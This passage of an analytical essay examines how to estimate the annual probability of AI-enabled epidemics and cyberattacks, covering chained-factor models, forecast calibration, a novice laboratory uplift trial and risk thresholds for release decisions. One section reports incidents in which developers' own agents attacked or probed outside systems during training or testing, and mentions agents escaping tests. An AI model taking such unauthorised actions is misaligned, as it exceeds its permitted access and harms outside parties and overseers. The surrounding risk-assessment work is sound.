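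Another choice lowers the result. People who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable or determined than average, so they should also be better at overcoming the practical obstacles. For this reason, Righetti's text raises the estimate for novices from about 20% to 50%, but the table uses 26%. Using 50% would make the annual probability with AI about 2%.

The least certain number is how often capable people attempt an attack. Righetti finds about two past cases in 30 years of people with science degrees who might have chosen this kind of weapon, which gives an estimate of 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates. Publicly listed attempts on the lives of US presidents give an estimate of 0.1, assuming the two kinds of violence are equally common. The chosen figure of 0.03 is about halfway between these estimates on a logarithmic scale. For biology PhDs, the range spans a factor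 of 100, from 0.03 to 3 per million, and laboratory trials cannot narrow it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.6% with it, but some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their similar medians support Righetti's estimates less than independent estimates would.

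The experts also estimated fewer capable people than Righetti but a higher risk per capable person, and these differences partly cancel in the annual probability. Their median estimates were 350,000 capable people with AI and an annual probability of 0.6%, compared with Righetti's 981,000 and 1.05%. Dividing the probability by the number of capable people gives a risk per person about 60% higher than Righetti's.

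### SaferAI's nine cyber models

In SaferAI's cyber models, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimate expected economic damage per year instead of the probability of a single disaster. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

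The model breaks the chance that an attack succeeds into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. It includes a tactic only if failure there would end the attack. If an attacker needs several techniques to complete a tactic, the model multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, the model uses P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Two techniques that each work 40% of the time would then give the attacker a 64% chance of completing the tactic.

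Each factor depends on a model's results on one of two benchmarks. Murray and colleagues generally use Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting real software. Neither benchmark tests deception, although phishing is central to some of the scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this gap and assume that the benchmarks still provide some information about steps that involve deception.

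The experts' answers must then be converted into probability distributions. People asked for a best guess tend to give the most likely value, which can be far below the mean when a distribution is skewed. For example, a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, can have its peak at 12.5% and its mean at 20%. Across five such steps, multiplying the peaks gives about a tenth of the result of multiplying the means. For each probability, Murray and colleagues therefore fit a beta distribution to each expert's best guess and range. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lowest and a highest value.

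In each run, the simulation draws all the factors from one expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about others. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 60% chance of success, and another 10 attempts with a 10% chance. They forecast 60 successful attacks and 1 successful attack, for an average of 30.5. Averaging each factor first gives 55 attempts with a 35% chance, or about 19 successful attacks, which is more than a third too low.

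Murray and colleagues ran the models at two levels of AI capability. The lower level represented the best AI of the time, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex, running o3, completed 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The higher level represented an AI that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks, and the estimates were significantly higher still. SaferAI relied mostly on simulated experts for these estimates. In the one scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts gave smaller increases than people did at both levels.

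None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Because the factors multiply, expected damage would rise by a factor of about 2.4 (1.25⁴) if AI raised each of them by a modest 25%.

The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because SaferAI included only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Murray and colleagues also warn against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts. The estimates for the higher level are probably more relevant now than those for the lower level, because OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

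### Dependent steps and missing routes

Multiplying average success rates gives too low an answer if the same attackers tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But 59% of the skilled attackers and almost none of the others get through all five steps, so the overall success rate is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

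The remedy is to ask for the chance of success at each step among attackers who passed all the earlier ones:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

In the example, these chances rise from 50% at the first step to nearly 90% at the last, because few unskilled attackers remain. Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider only the step immediately before. This gives the right answer if attackers can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues note that attackers may use the tactics in a different order. An expert who considered only the previous step would get 23% in the example, which is much better than 3.1% but still too low.

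Attacks can also depend on one another. Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance a year of carrying out a major attack. If they are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 9.6%. But if all ten succeed in a year when someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, and none succeed otherwise, the chance is 1%. The expected number of attacks is 0.1 a year in both cases, but in the second case all ten happen close together, which makes them harder to respond to.

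A product of probabilities also covers only the route the analyst modelled. Righetti's estimate leaves out states, better-resourced groups and other kinds of weapon. SaferAI favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed combinations it considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible for a baseline, but AI might make some of those combinations realistic. Leaving out many unlikely routes can make the estimate much too low. If an analyst models one route with a 5% annual probability and misses ten independent routes with 2% each, the total annual probability is 22%.

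### Fat tails

Average damage is hard to estimate when a few very large events account for most of it. Righetti compares several estimates of how many people die in an epidemic that takes off. Most of the averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The average therefore depends heavily on events for which there is hardly any data.

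If epidemic deaths follow a fat-tailed distribution, expected deaths can depend heavily on the analyst's choice of a maximum, which nobody can test. Suppose every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and the chance of exceeding a given number of deaths is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so exceeding a toll a hundred times larger is a tenth as likely. If the worst possible epidemic kills 10 million people, the average is about 320,000 deaths. If the worst kills a billion, the average is about 3.2 million. Raising the maximum this way increases expected deaths tenfold without changing the probability of an epidemic.

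The probability of exceeding a stated level of harm and the expected damage can change by very different amounts, which is a reason to report both. Righetti considers a further threshold, for AI that helps discover new threats. If AI crosses this threshold as well as the other two, the annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

SaferAI's method probably understates the chance of extreme damage. A PERT distribution has a maximum, so no simulated attack can do more damage than the limit that the expert's answers imply. Even so, when Murray and colleagues combined the human experts' answers for ransomware, the mean damage exceeded three quarters of the simulated results.

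### Attackers who adapt

The US government ran into many of these problems in 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of terrorists using 28 biological agents. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (National Research Council, 2008) criticizes the assessment in detail. The assessment followed each attack through 17 stages, from the terrorists' first decision to the authorities' response, and assigned a probability to every choice. In theory, this allowed as many as 350 million paths for each agent, based on as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities.

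The committee objected mainly to treating terrorists' choices as random events, like equipment failures. Terrorists watch what defenders do and choose accordingly. In the assessment, experts fixed the probability of each choice in advance, so the probability of terrorists choosing a particular agent would have stayed the same even if a discovery had made it far more deadly. The committee wanted these probabilities derived from an analysis of terrorists' goals.

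Assuming that attackers won't change methods can make a safeguard look much more effective than it is. Suppose 80% of attackers use a method that works 10% of the time, and the rest use one that works 8% of the time, for an overall success rate of 9.6%. A safeguard then cuts the first method's success rate to 1%. The overall rate falls to 2.4% if attackers keep their methods, but only to 8% if they all switch to the second one. An AI developer faces the same problem when people who fail to get help from its model can turn to a competitor's.

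The Department also tried to account for terrorists who attack repeatedly until someone stops them. If the first attack succeeds and each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected total number of successful attacks is 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. The Department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee complained, the Department's analysts at the Battelle institute supplied a replacement formula, which gave 91. The committee added that even a correct formula would rest on the doubtful assumption that the probabilities stay the same after an attack, because any detected attack would change the defences.

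The published results were also impossible to check, because the Department had divided them by an undisclosed constant to make the average risks of the 28 agents add up to 1. As the committee pointed out, if better detection and response cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the published figures would change. An AI developer that reported only how its risks compared with one another would also hide how large they were.

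Experts had supplied a full distribution for each probability. The committee thought much of this detail was unnecessary, because it had shown that the overall distribution of deaths depended only on the means. Analysts can use the means alone for a chain of steps only if errors at different steps are unrelated, which is unlikely when one expert is pessimistic at every step. SaferAI has a better reason to keep the full distributions, since it draws on one expert at a time.

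The committee advised the Department to drop the stage that estimated how often terrorists start an attack, and to assess hypothetical attacks by capable opponents instead. Without attempt rates, Righetti could report how many people would be able to cause an epidemic and how bad it might be, but not the chance of one in a year. That would still be enough to compare many safeguards, though not to check a model against a limit on annual risk.

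### Many narrow estimates or one direct estimate

Supporters of the chain prefer it to asking experts directly for the annual probability of harm because evidence usually concerns the parts. Education statistics help estimate the number of graduates, and a trial helps estimate their success in the laboratory, but neither gives the chance of an epidemic. When one part changes, analysts can update it and keep the rest. Murray and colleagues also argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, as in the comparison between Righetti and the expert reviewers.

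A direct estimate lets people include whatever the chain leaves out, such as unlisted routes and attackers who change their plans. It also avoids a bias that grows with the number of steps. If experts never give any step more than a 90% chance of success, their combined estimate for a 14-step attack can't exceed 23%, however easy the attack is. Righetti notes a related problem. A 3% error rate at each step implies a 65% chance of completing a 14-step procedure, but someone who has already got ten steps right is probably skilled and less likely to fail at the eleventh.

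Breaking the question into parts doesn't always make it easier, either. Answers to the survey that Righetti uses suggested between 1 and 100 attempts a year per million biology PhDs. Righetti treats this as an upper bound and suspects that some respondents misread the question. Putting 10 per million into the model would give an annual epidemic probability of about 4% without AI, from that group alone. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 0.3% when they estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic directly. Their figure covers only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is still too large to ignore. People have little feel for the difference between one in a million and ten in a million, and because the model multiplies its estimates together, an error in this one carries through to the result.

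In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that it is hard to be confident in a result based on many uncertain claims, but they believe that ranges and simulation still allow claims with high confidence. This is too optimistic, because a simulation reflects only the uncertainty that experts have stated. If the model omits a route to harm or understates how closely the steps are linked, running more simulations will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

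Righetti combined the two approaches. The reviewers estimated each part, saw the annual probability that the model calculated from their estimates, and then gave an "all things considered" figure that could differ from it. Several reviewers changed the figure, but overall the model's results were close to their final views. Because the reviewers had just seen the model's result, this closeness is only weak evidence that the two methods agree. A stronger test would be to ask half the reviewers for the annual probability before showing them the model.

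A chain of five or six factors, checked against direct estimates from people who haven't seen the chain, seems better than either method alone. If the chain gives 1% and the direct estimates give 0.1%, analysts should ask the direct estimators which factor they think is ten times too high, rather than simply settle on a figure in between. If nobody can name one, the direct estimates may be little more than a feeling that the harm is unlikely. If they all name the attempt rate, more laboratory trials won't settle the disagreement, and analysts need evidence about how many people want to cause such harm.

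## Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated

A chain of factors and a direct estimate can give different annual probabilities for the same harm. Weather forecasters check their probabilities every day by counting how often the weather they forecast happens. Catastrophes are too rare for analysts to settle the difference this way, so they have to test something else.

### How to score forecasts

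A reliability diagram shows whether a forecaster is calibrated. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If a forecaster gave 200 events a 10% probability and 30 of them happened, the point is at 15%, above the diagonal, so the forecaster understated the risk.

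The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − o)² over a set of forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless, and the Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the rest, and is also perfectly calibrated, scores 0.17. Similarly, a conversion that gave every capability tier the same average probability might be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell High from Critical.

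Conservative upper bounds need a different test from best estimates. If hazards with an upper bound of 5% cause harm 1% of the time, the bound has held, but the same result would count against a best estimate of 5%.

### A quiet decade

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, experts put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable models. Suppose two analysts defend these figures as rival estimates of the same risk, and ten years pass without an epidemic. The chance of that is 97% (0.997¹⁰) if the lower figure is right and 86% (0.985¹⁰) if the higher one is, so the odds on the higher figure fall by only about 11%. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would still give the higher figure a 47% chance of being right, and would need almost 250 years without an epidemic to reach odds of 20 to 1 against that figure.

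A reliability diagram doesn't help here. With ten yearly forecasts of 1.5%, the share of years with an epidemic can only be a multiple of 10%, so the point can't fall on the diagonal even if the forecast is perfect. After a decade without an epidemic, the Brier score is 0.000009 for the analyst who said 0.3% and 0.000225 for the one who said 1.5%, and it would be zero, the best possible score, for someone who had called an epidemic impossible.

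Combining many kinds of harm would give analysts more events to check their forecasts against. If they gave 50 different harms a 1% chance each year, they should expect five events in ten years. If the harms were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 4%, so seeing that few would suggest that the forecasts were too high. But this would test the average of the 50 forecasts, not the one for epidemics, and the result would come years after developers had replaced the models that the forecasts described.

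### A nearer event on the same path

Analysts can instead test forecasts of earlier events on the route to harm, if those events happen often or researchers can arrange them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that testing the risk of a biological attack from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of how a model could help.

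For years, studies measured only the earliest steps toward an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of whether language models help people find information and plan a biological attack. The researchers knew of no empirical work connecting that help to the later steps.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory version of the test. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves techniques used in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced can't replicate on its own. All participants could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models of the time, without safety classifiers. Participants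 received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
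| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the trial reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, four people with language models and five without completed the core tasks. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that one or two lucky participants can change such a result a lot. They had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

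Some results suggest a small benefit. People with AI models got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, chosen after the results were in, estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But heavier users of the AI models did no better at cell culture than lighter users, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

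The difference in completing the core tasks was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. The laboratory threshold in Righetti's epidemic model was a gain of 10 points, so mid-2025 models had probably not crossed it. The match isn't exact, because Righetti had in mind graduates working for three months on a different task.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table gives their median forecasts for the three core tasks.

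| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists forecast least accurately even though they know the techniques best, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the techniques are to learn. But the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant, so one trial can't establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

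The median forecast implied about 21 successes among the 77 people with models, and there were four. That gap is far too large to be chance, so forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model. For the internet group, the forecast implied nine successes and there were five, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters may have been closer on the relative benefit, because their forecast of a 2.25-fold gain (27 ÷ 12) is inside the trial's interval. The distinction matters when applying the result to a harder task, where a gain of 15 percentage points may be impossible but a doubling is not.

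Forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If skill at forecasting the trial carried over to forecasting outbreaks, the most accurate people should have agreed more closely than everyone else on outbreak risk, but they agreed only a little more. The institute used 12 questions about the trial to identify the 15 most accurate people, whose median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of about 70, compared with a factor of 200 for everyone.

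The whole group's estimates were closer together in the later survey, but this agreement isn't evidence of accuracy, because forecasters had by then seen each other's predictions as well as the result.

The fivefold uplift mentioned earlier comes from a question about a future trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with models and still only 5% without them, the median outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with models, it rose to 1.3%. These medians lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% when no novices succeed and rises by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success. On this reading, a fivefold uplift only roughly doubles the risk because most of the 0.3% comes from accidents, skilled attackers and other causes that don't depend on novices.

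These answers are harder to reconcile with the original forecasts. The median forecaster expected 27% of people with models to succeed in 2025 and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%, yet the median risk was 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded. Perhaps forecasters took a sudden jump from 5% to 25% as a sign that AI was advancing fast in other ways. Either way, the doubling reflects a belief about how laboratory skill affects outbreaks, and no outcome has tested that belief.

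The trial also didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of running a whole project. It didn't test teams of experts either. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, expects trials of experts working on novel weapons to be substantially harder to design.

### A result that ages

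Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines participants' notebooks and chat logs from the DNA task to see why the 2025 models didn't help more. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 had seemed to choose the right pieces of DNA, but many requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

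That makes the success rate at the hands-on part as high as 41%, rather than 21% (12 out of 56). Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been 25 successes instead of 12. If the number who completed all three core tasks had also doubled, the rate for all three would have been nearly 11%, which the institute's forecasters don't expect until 2030. These estimates are probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, they are a good reason not to use the 2025 result as an estimate for a current model.

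In computer-based tests by Scale Labs and its academic partners, novices with language models consistently outperformed people limited to internet search, and beat trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. The laboratory trial gave a different result, so an analyst shouldn't treat those scores as a forecast of success in the laboratory.

METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for building a leading biology benchmark, but it took a four-person team more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

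### Cyberattacks happen often enough to count

Forecasts of harm itself are easier to score for cyber attacks. Police, insurers and security companies collect data on each factor in SaferAI's cyber models. Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 successful ransomware attacks of a defined size next year. If the forecast is right and attacks are independent, the count should usually fall within about 60 of 1,000, so a count of 1,500 would show within a year that the forecast was wrong. Even a forecast of ten attacks can be tested, because the count should fall between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time.

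Analysts can use these counts to test forecasts of total risk. To score a forecast of uplift, they also need to know how many attacks there would have been without AI, which is hard to estimate because victims rarely know what tools the criminals used. A rise from 1,000 reported attacks to 1,100 might come from a new model or from a law that requires more companies to report attacks. Analysts could compare the kinds of attack that a new model makes much easier with the kinds it hardly affects, though criminals may switch from one kind to the other.

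A good record on common attacks is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare, enormous ones. Suppose 100 attacks a year cost over $10 million each and ten of those cost over $100 million, so that a loss ten times larger is a tenth as likely. Extending that pattern to larger losses gives a 0.5% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, one costing over $200 billion. If 16 attacks had passed $100 million instead of ten, the same method would give about 3.7%. Rates of 10 and 16 a year are barely distinguishable from one year's data, so forecasters could have an excellent record on ordinary attacks and still be wrong by a factor of seven about the chance of a catastrophic one.

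### Incidents involving developers' own agents

In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents, including the compromise of Hugging Face, in which their own agents attacked or probed outside systems during training or testing. These real outcomes bear on one of OpenAI's two pathways to cyber harm, a model taking unauthorised actions. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of models in a tier would not give a reliable probability.

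To calculate how often incidents happen, outsiders would need to know how many runs there were. Three incidents would be a rate of one in 1,000 if there were 3,000 runs, but one in a million if there were 3 million. Outsiders would also need to know how long the runs lasted and which ones gave agents access to tools that could do damage. They would need a rule for counting incidents, too. If hundreds of copies of an agent join one attack, that is closer to one event than to hundreds, because the copies share a cause. An agent that is still in training may not have a tier yet, so it may be unclear which tier an incident it causes should count toward.

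Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and can disclose only those they notice. Test conditions can raise or lower the incident rate compared with ordinary use. Developers may give agents hacking tasks and switch off safeguards that apply to customers, which makes incidents more likely. But they may also watch tests more closely and stop an agent before it does damage.

An incident can still be strong evidence against a very low estimate. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the chance of agents breaking into an outside system in a given year is 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is 20%. After one break-in, they should be about 96% confident in the higher figure. They don't need to know the number of runs, because their estimate is for a year. But the incident has to be one the estimate covers, so an agent escaping from a test doesn't contradict an estimate for released models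 only. These incidents are also far less serious than the severe harm in OpenAI's definition, so they can test a forecast of unauthorised actions but not one of catastrophe.

### Wrong about models, or wrong about harm

Expert panels have tended to underestimate what AI models can do. One model matched top virologists on a test years before most experts in the 2025 biorisk survey expected. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that benchmark results have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. More recently, SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model outscored every expert who had taken its virology test.

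But in the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much. The two records are compatible because forecasters can underestimate what models can do on a test and still overestimate what people achieve with them.

The distinction matters for converting tiers into probabilities because an overall forecast can be right even when the probabilities behind it are wrong. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that models reach some capability next year, and a 5% chance of harm if they do, with no risk otherwise. The expert's overall forecast is 0.5%. If models were in fact certain to reach the capability, but the chance of harm was only 0.5%, that forecast would be exactly right, because the expert's estimate was ten times too low for the capability and ten times too high for harm. Anyone who then used the expert's 5% for a model that has the capability would overstate the risk tenfold.

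A conversion needs only the chance of harm once a model has reached the capability, and the anchor question takes that capability as given. Experts underestimated how soon models would reach each level, but that error alone is not a reason to raise every probability of harm. They may also have misjudged the harm, but showing that requires separate evidence.

### A testing routine

Before a trial or reporting year begins, a developer should record its forecasts, the date, and who will decide what happened. It should also record the model version, access rules and safeguards that the forecasts assume. Forecasts should include ranges as well as best guesses, so that reviewers can check how often the ranges contain the result. METR found registered predictions a very useful reference point for interpreting the 2025 trial.

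Forecasters should also write down in advance how each possible result would change their estimate of the final harm. This stops them from explaining away an unwelcome result. It also lets reviewers check that the revised estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the present estimate, as with anchor points.

Once results come in, reviewers score each step separately. Capability forecasts are the easiest to score, but the tests need replacing as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks.

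| Forecast | What can score it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model's capability | Hard benchmark tasks | Scores may not reflect what people achieve |
| Novices' success in the laboratory | Repeated randomised trials | Results lag behind new models |
| Safeguard failures | Attempts by skilled testers | Real attackers may try other methods |
| Common cyberattacks | Annual counts and losses | AI's contribution is unclear |
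| Attempts at mass harm | Very few past cases | Too rare to score |
| Catastrophe | Nothing within a useful time | Too rare to score |

Recalibration means correcting future forecasts for errors in past ones. If forecasters' estimates of laboratory success turn out to be double the actual rates over several trials, analysts can halve the next estimate before using it in the rest of the chain. This also halves the final probability if the chain multiplies success rates and nothing else changes. Analysts shouldn't apply the same correction to attempt rates or damage, which the trials didn't measure. A single trial with nine successes in all is too little data to set a correction factor, even if it is enough to show that the 27% estimate was too high.

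The developer should then publish the final probability with a list of the factors nobody has been able to score and the range for each. For Righetti's model, the list would start with the hundredfold range for attempts by biology PhDs.

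## Using the result in a release decision

Once a developer has an annual probability of harm, it can compare that figure with a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies in other industries estimate a risk, compare it with a limit set in advance, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and estimate again.

Some regulators set two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A company whose risk falls between the limits has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call a risk reduced to that point "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

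### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

The forecasts made after the 2025 laboratory trial illustrate the middle step. The median forecast of the annual risk of a large outbreak was 0.3%, or 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with a model. If a government allowed AI to add at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk, the developer would set its capability threshold no higher than a 25% success rate. It might choose 15% to leave a margin, since the added risk there would be half the limit if risk rose in a straight line between the two forecasts. It would then run the trial on each new model and strengthen its safeguards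 whenever the success rate reached 15%, without estimating the outbreak risk again.

A trial result is much easier to check than the chance of an outbreak, but the threshold still depends on unreliable forecasts. If each extra success adds five times as much risk as forecasters think, a threshold of 15% allows risk to rise by 1 percentage point instead of 0.2. Setting the threshold in advance still helps, because the developer estimates the risk before it has a finished model waiting for release and a strong reason to want a low answer. However, the threshold goes out of date when safeguards or the number of likely attackers change. Koessler and colleagues therefore also see value in comparing risk estimates directly with the limit, as a second check.

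They want risk thresholds to inform both kinds of decision without determining either. A developer whose estimate is over the limit might have to run extra evaluations, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. It could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax, if the capability brings large benefits or the developer has good reason to distrust the estimate. This exception is very wide, because there is nearly always a reason to distrust an estimate of a rare catastrophe. It would be safer if the developer had to give its reasons in writing to someone who could overrule it.

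In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

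The survey's charts appear to list statements in order of support. Among ten statements about the uses of thresholds, using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions ranks second and using them to help set capability thresholds ranks last. Koessler and colleagues' proposal has the opposite emphasis. Among eight qualities a threshold might have, being verifiable ranks first and being quantitative ranks last. These rankings don't show that experts reject the proposal, because a statement can rank last and still have majority support. Schuett and colleagues also didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, though some participants questioned this anyway.

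### Where the limit comes from

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Yet for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Limits copied from other industries can also be impossible to meet. Under the Dutch nuclear industry's formula, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be 100 times less likely, and the limit for 10,000 deaths is one in 100 billion a year. Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic at least that deadly, without AI, at 0.15% a year, which is 150 million times higher. A limit on total risk copied from the Dutch formula would therefore rule out every model, including one that added no risk.

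For risks that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on uplift stated in percentage points, because a relative limit would treat a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks the same as a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The limit also depends on how many routes to harm it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A developer that applied a 1% annual limit to each of ten independent attack scenarios could meet every limit and still accept a total risk of 9.6% a year.

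OpenAI's framework defines severe harm but gives no probability for it. Righetti estimates that an AI crossing the two capability thresholds in the epidemic model would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion, and concludes that this meets OpenAI's definition. Righetti takes the definition's financial minimum to be $100 billion, but OpenAI now sets it at hundreds of billions. The estimate therefore meets the minimum for deaths, which is in the thousands, but not the financial minimum. With the median estimates from Righetti's reviewers, the increase is 6,000 deaths a year, or about $50 billion at the same value per death.

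A larger problem is that Righetti compares a yearly average with a definition that seems to describe the size of a disaster. In the model, such an epidemic takes off in about 1 year in 100 and kills about 2.5 million people, which is far beyond severe harm however the definition is interpreted. The remaining question is whether a 1% chance of this each year is too high, and OpenAI hasn't published a limit that would answer it.

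### What the EU accepts

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) using at least state-of-the-art methods. They can express the result in numbers or words. The measure's examples include a score of "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore comply without giving a numerical probability, and a matrix filled in with words has all the faults that Cox and others found.

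Measure 4.1 covers how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. They define tiers by model capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies or risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI as a signatory. OpenAI's public cybersecurity scale ends at Critical, which Astra has reached, so OpenAI would need to add a cyber tier above it to satisfy this measure.

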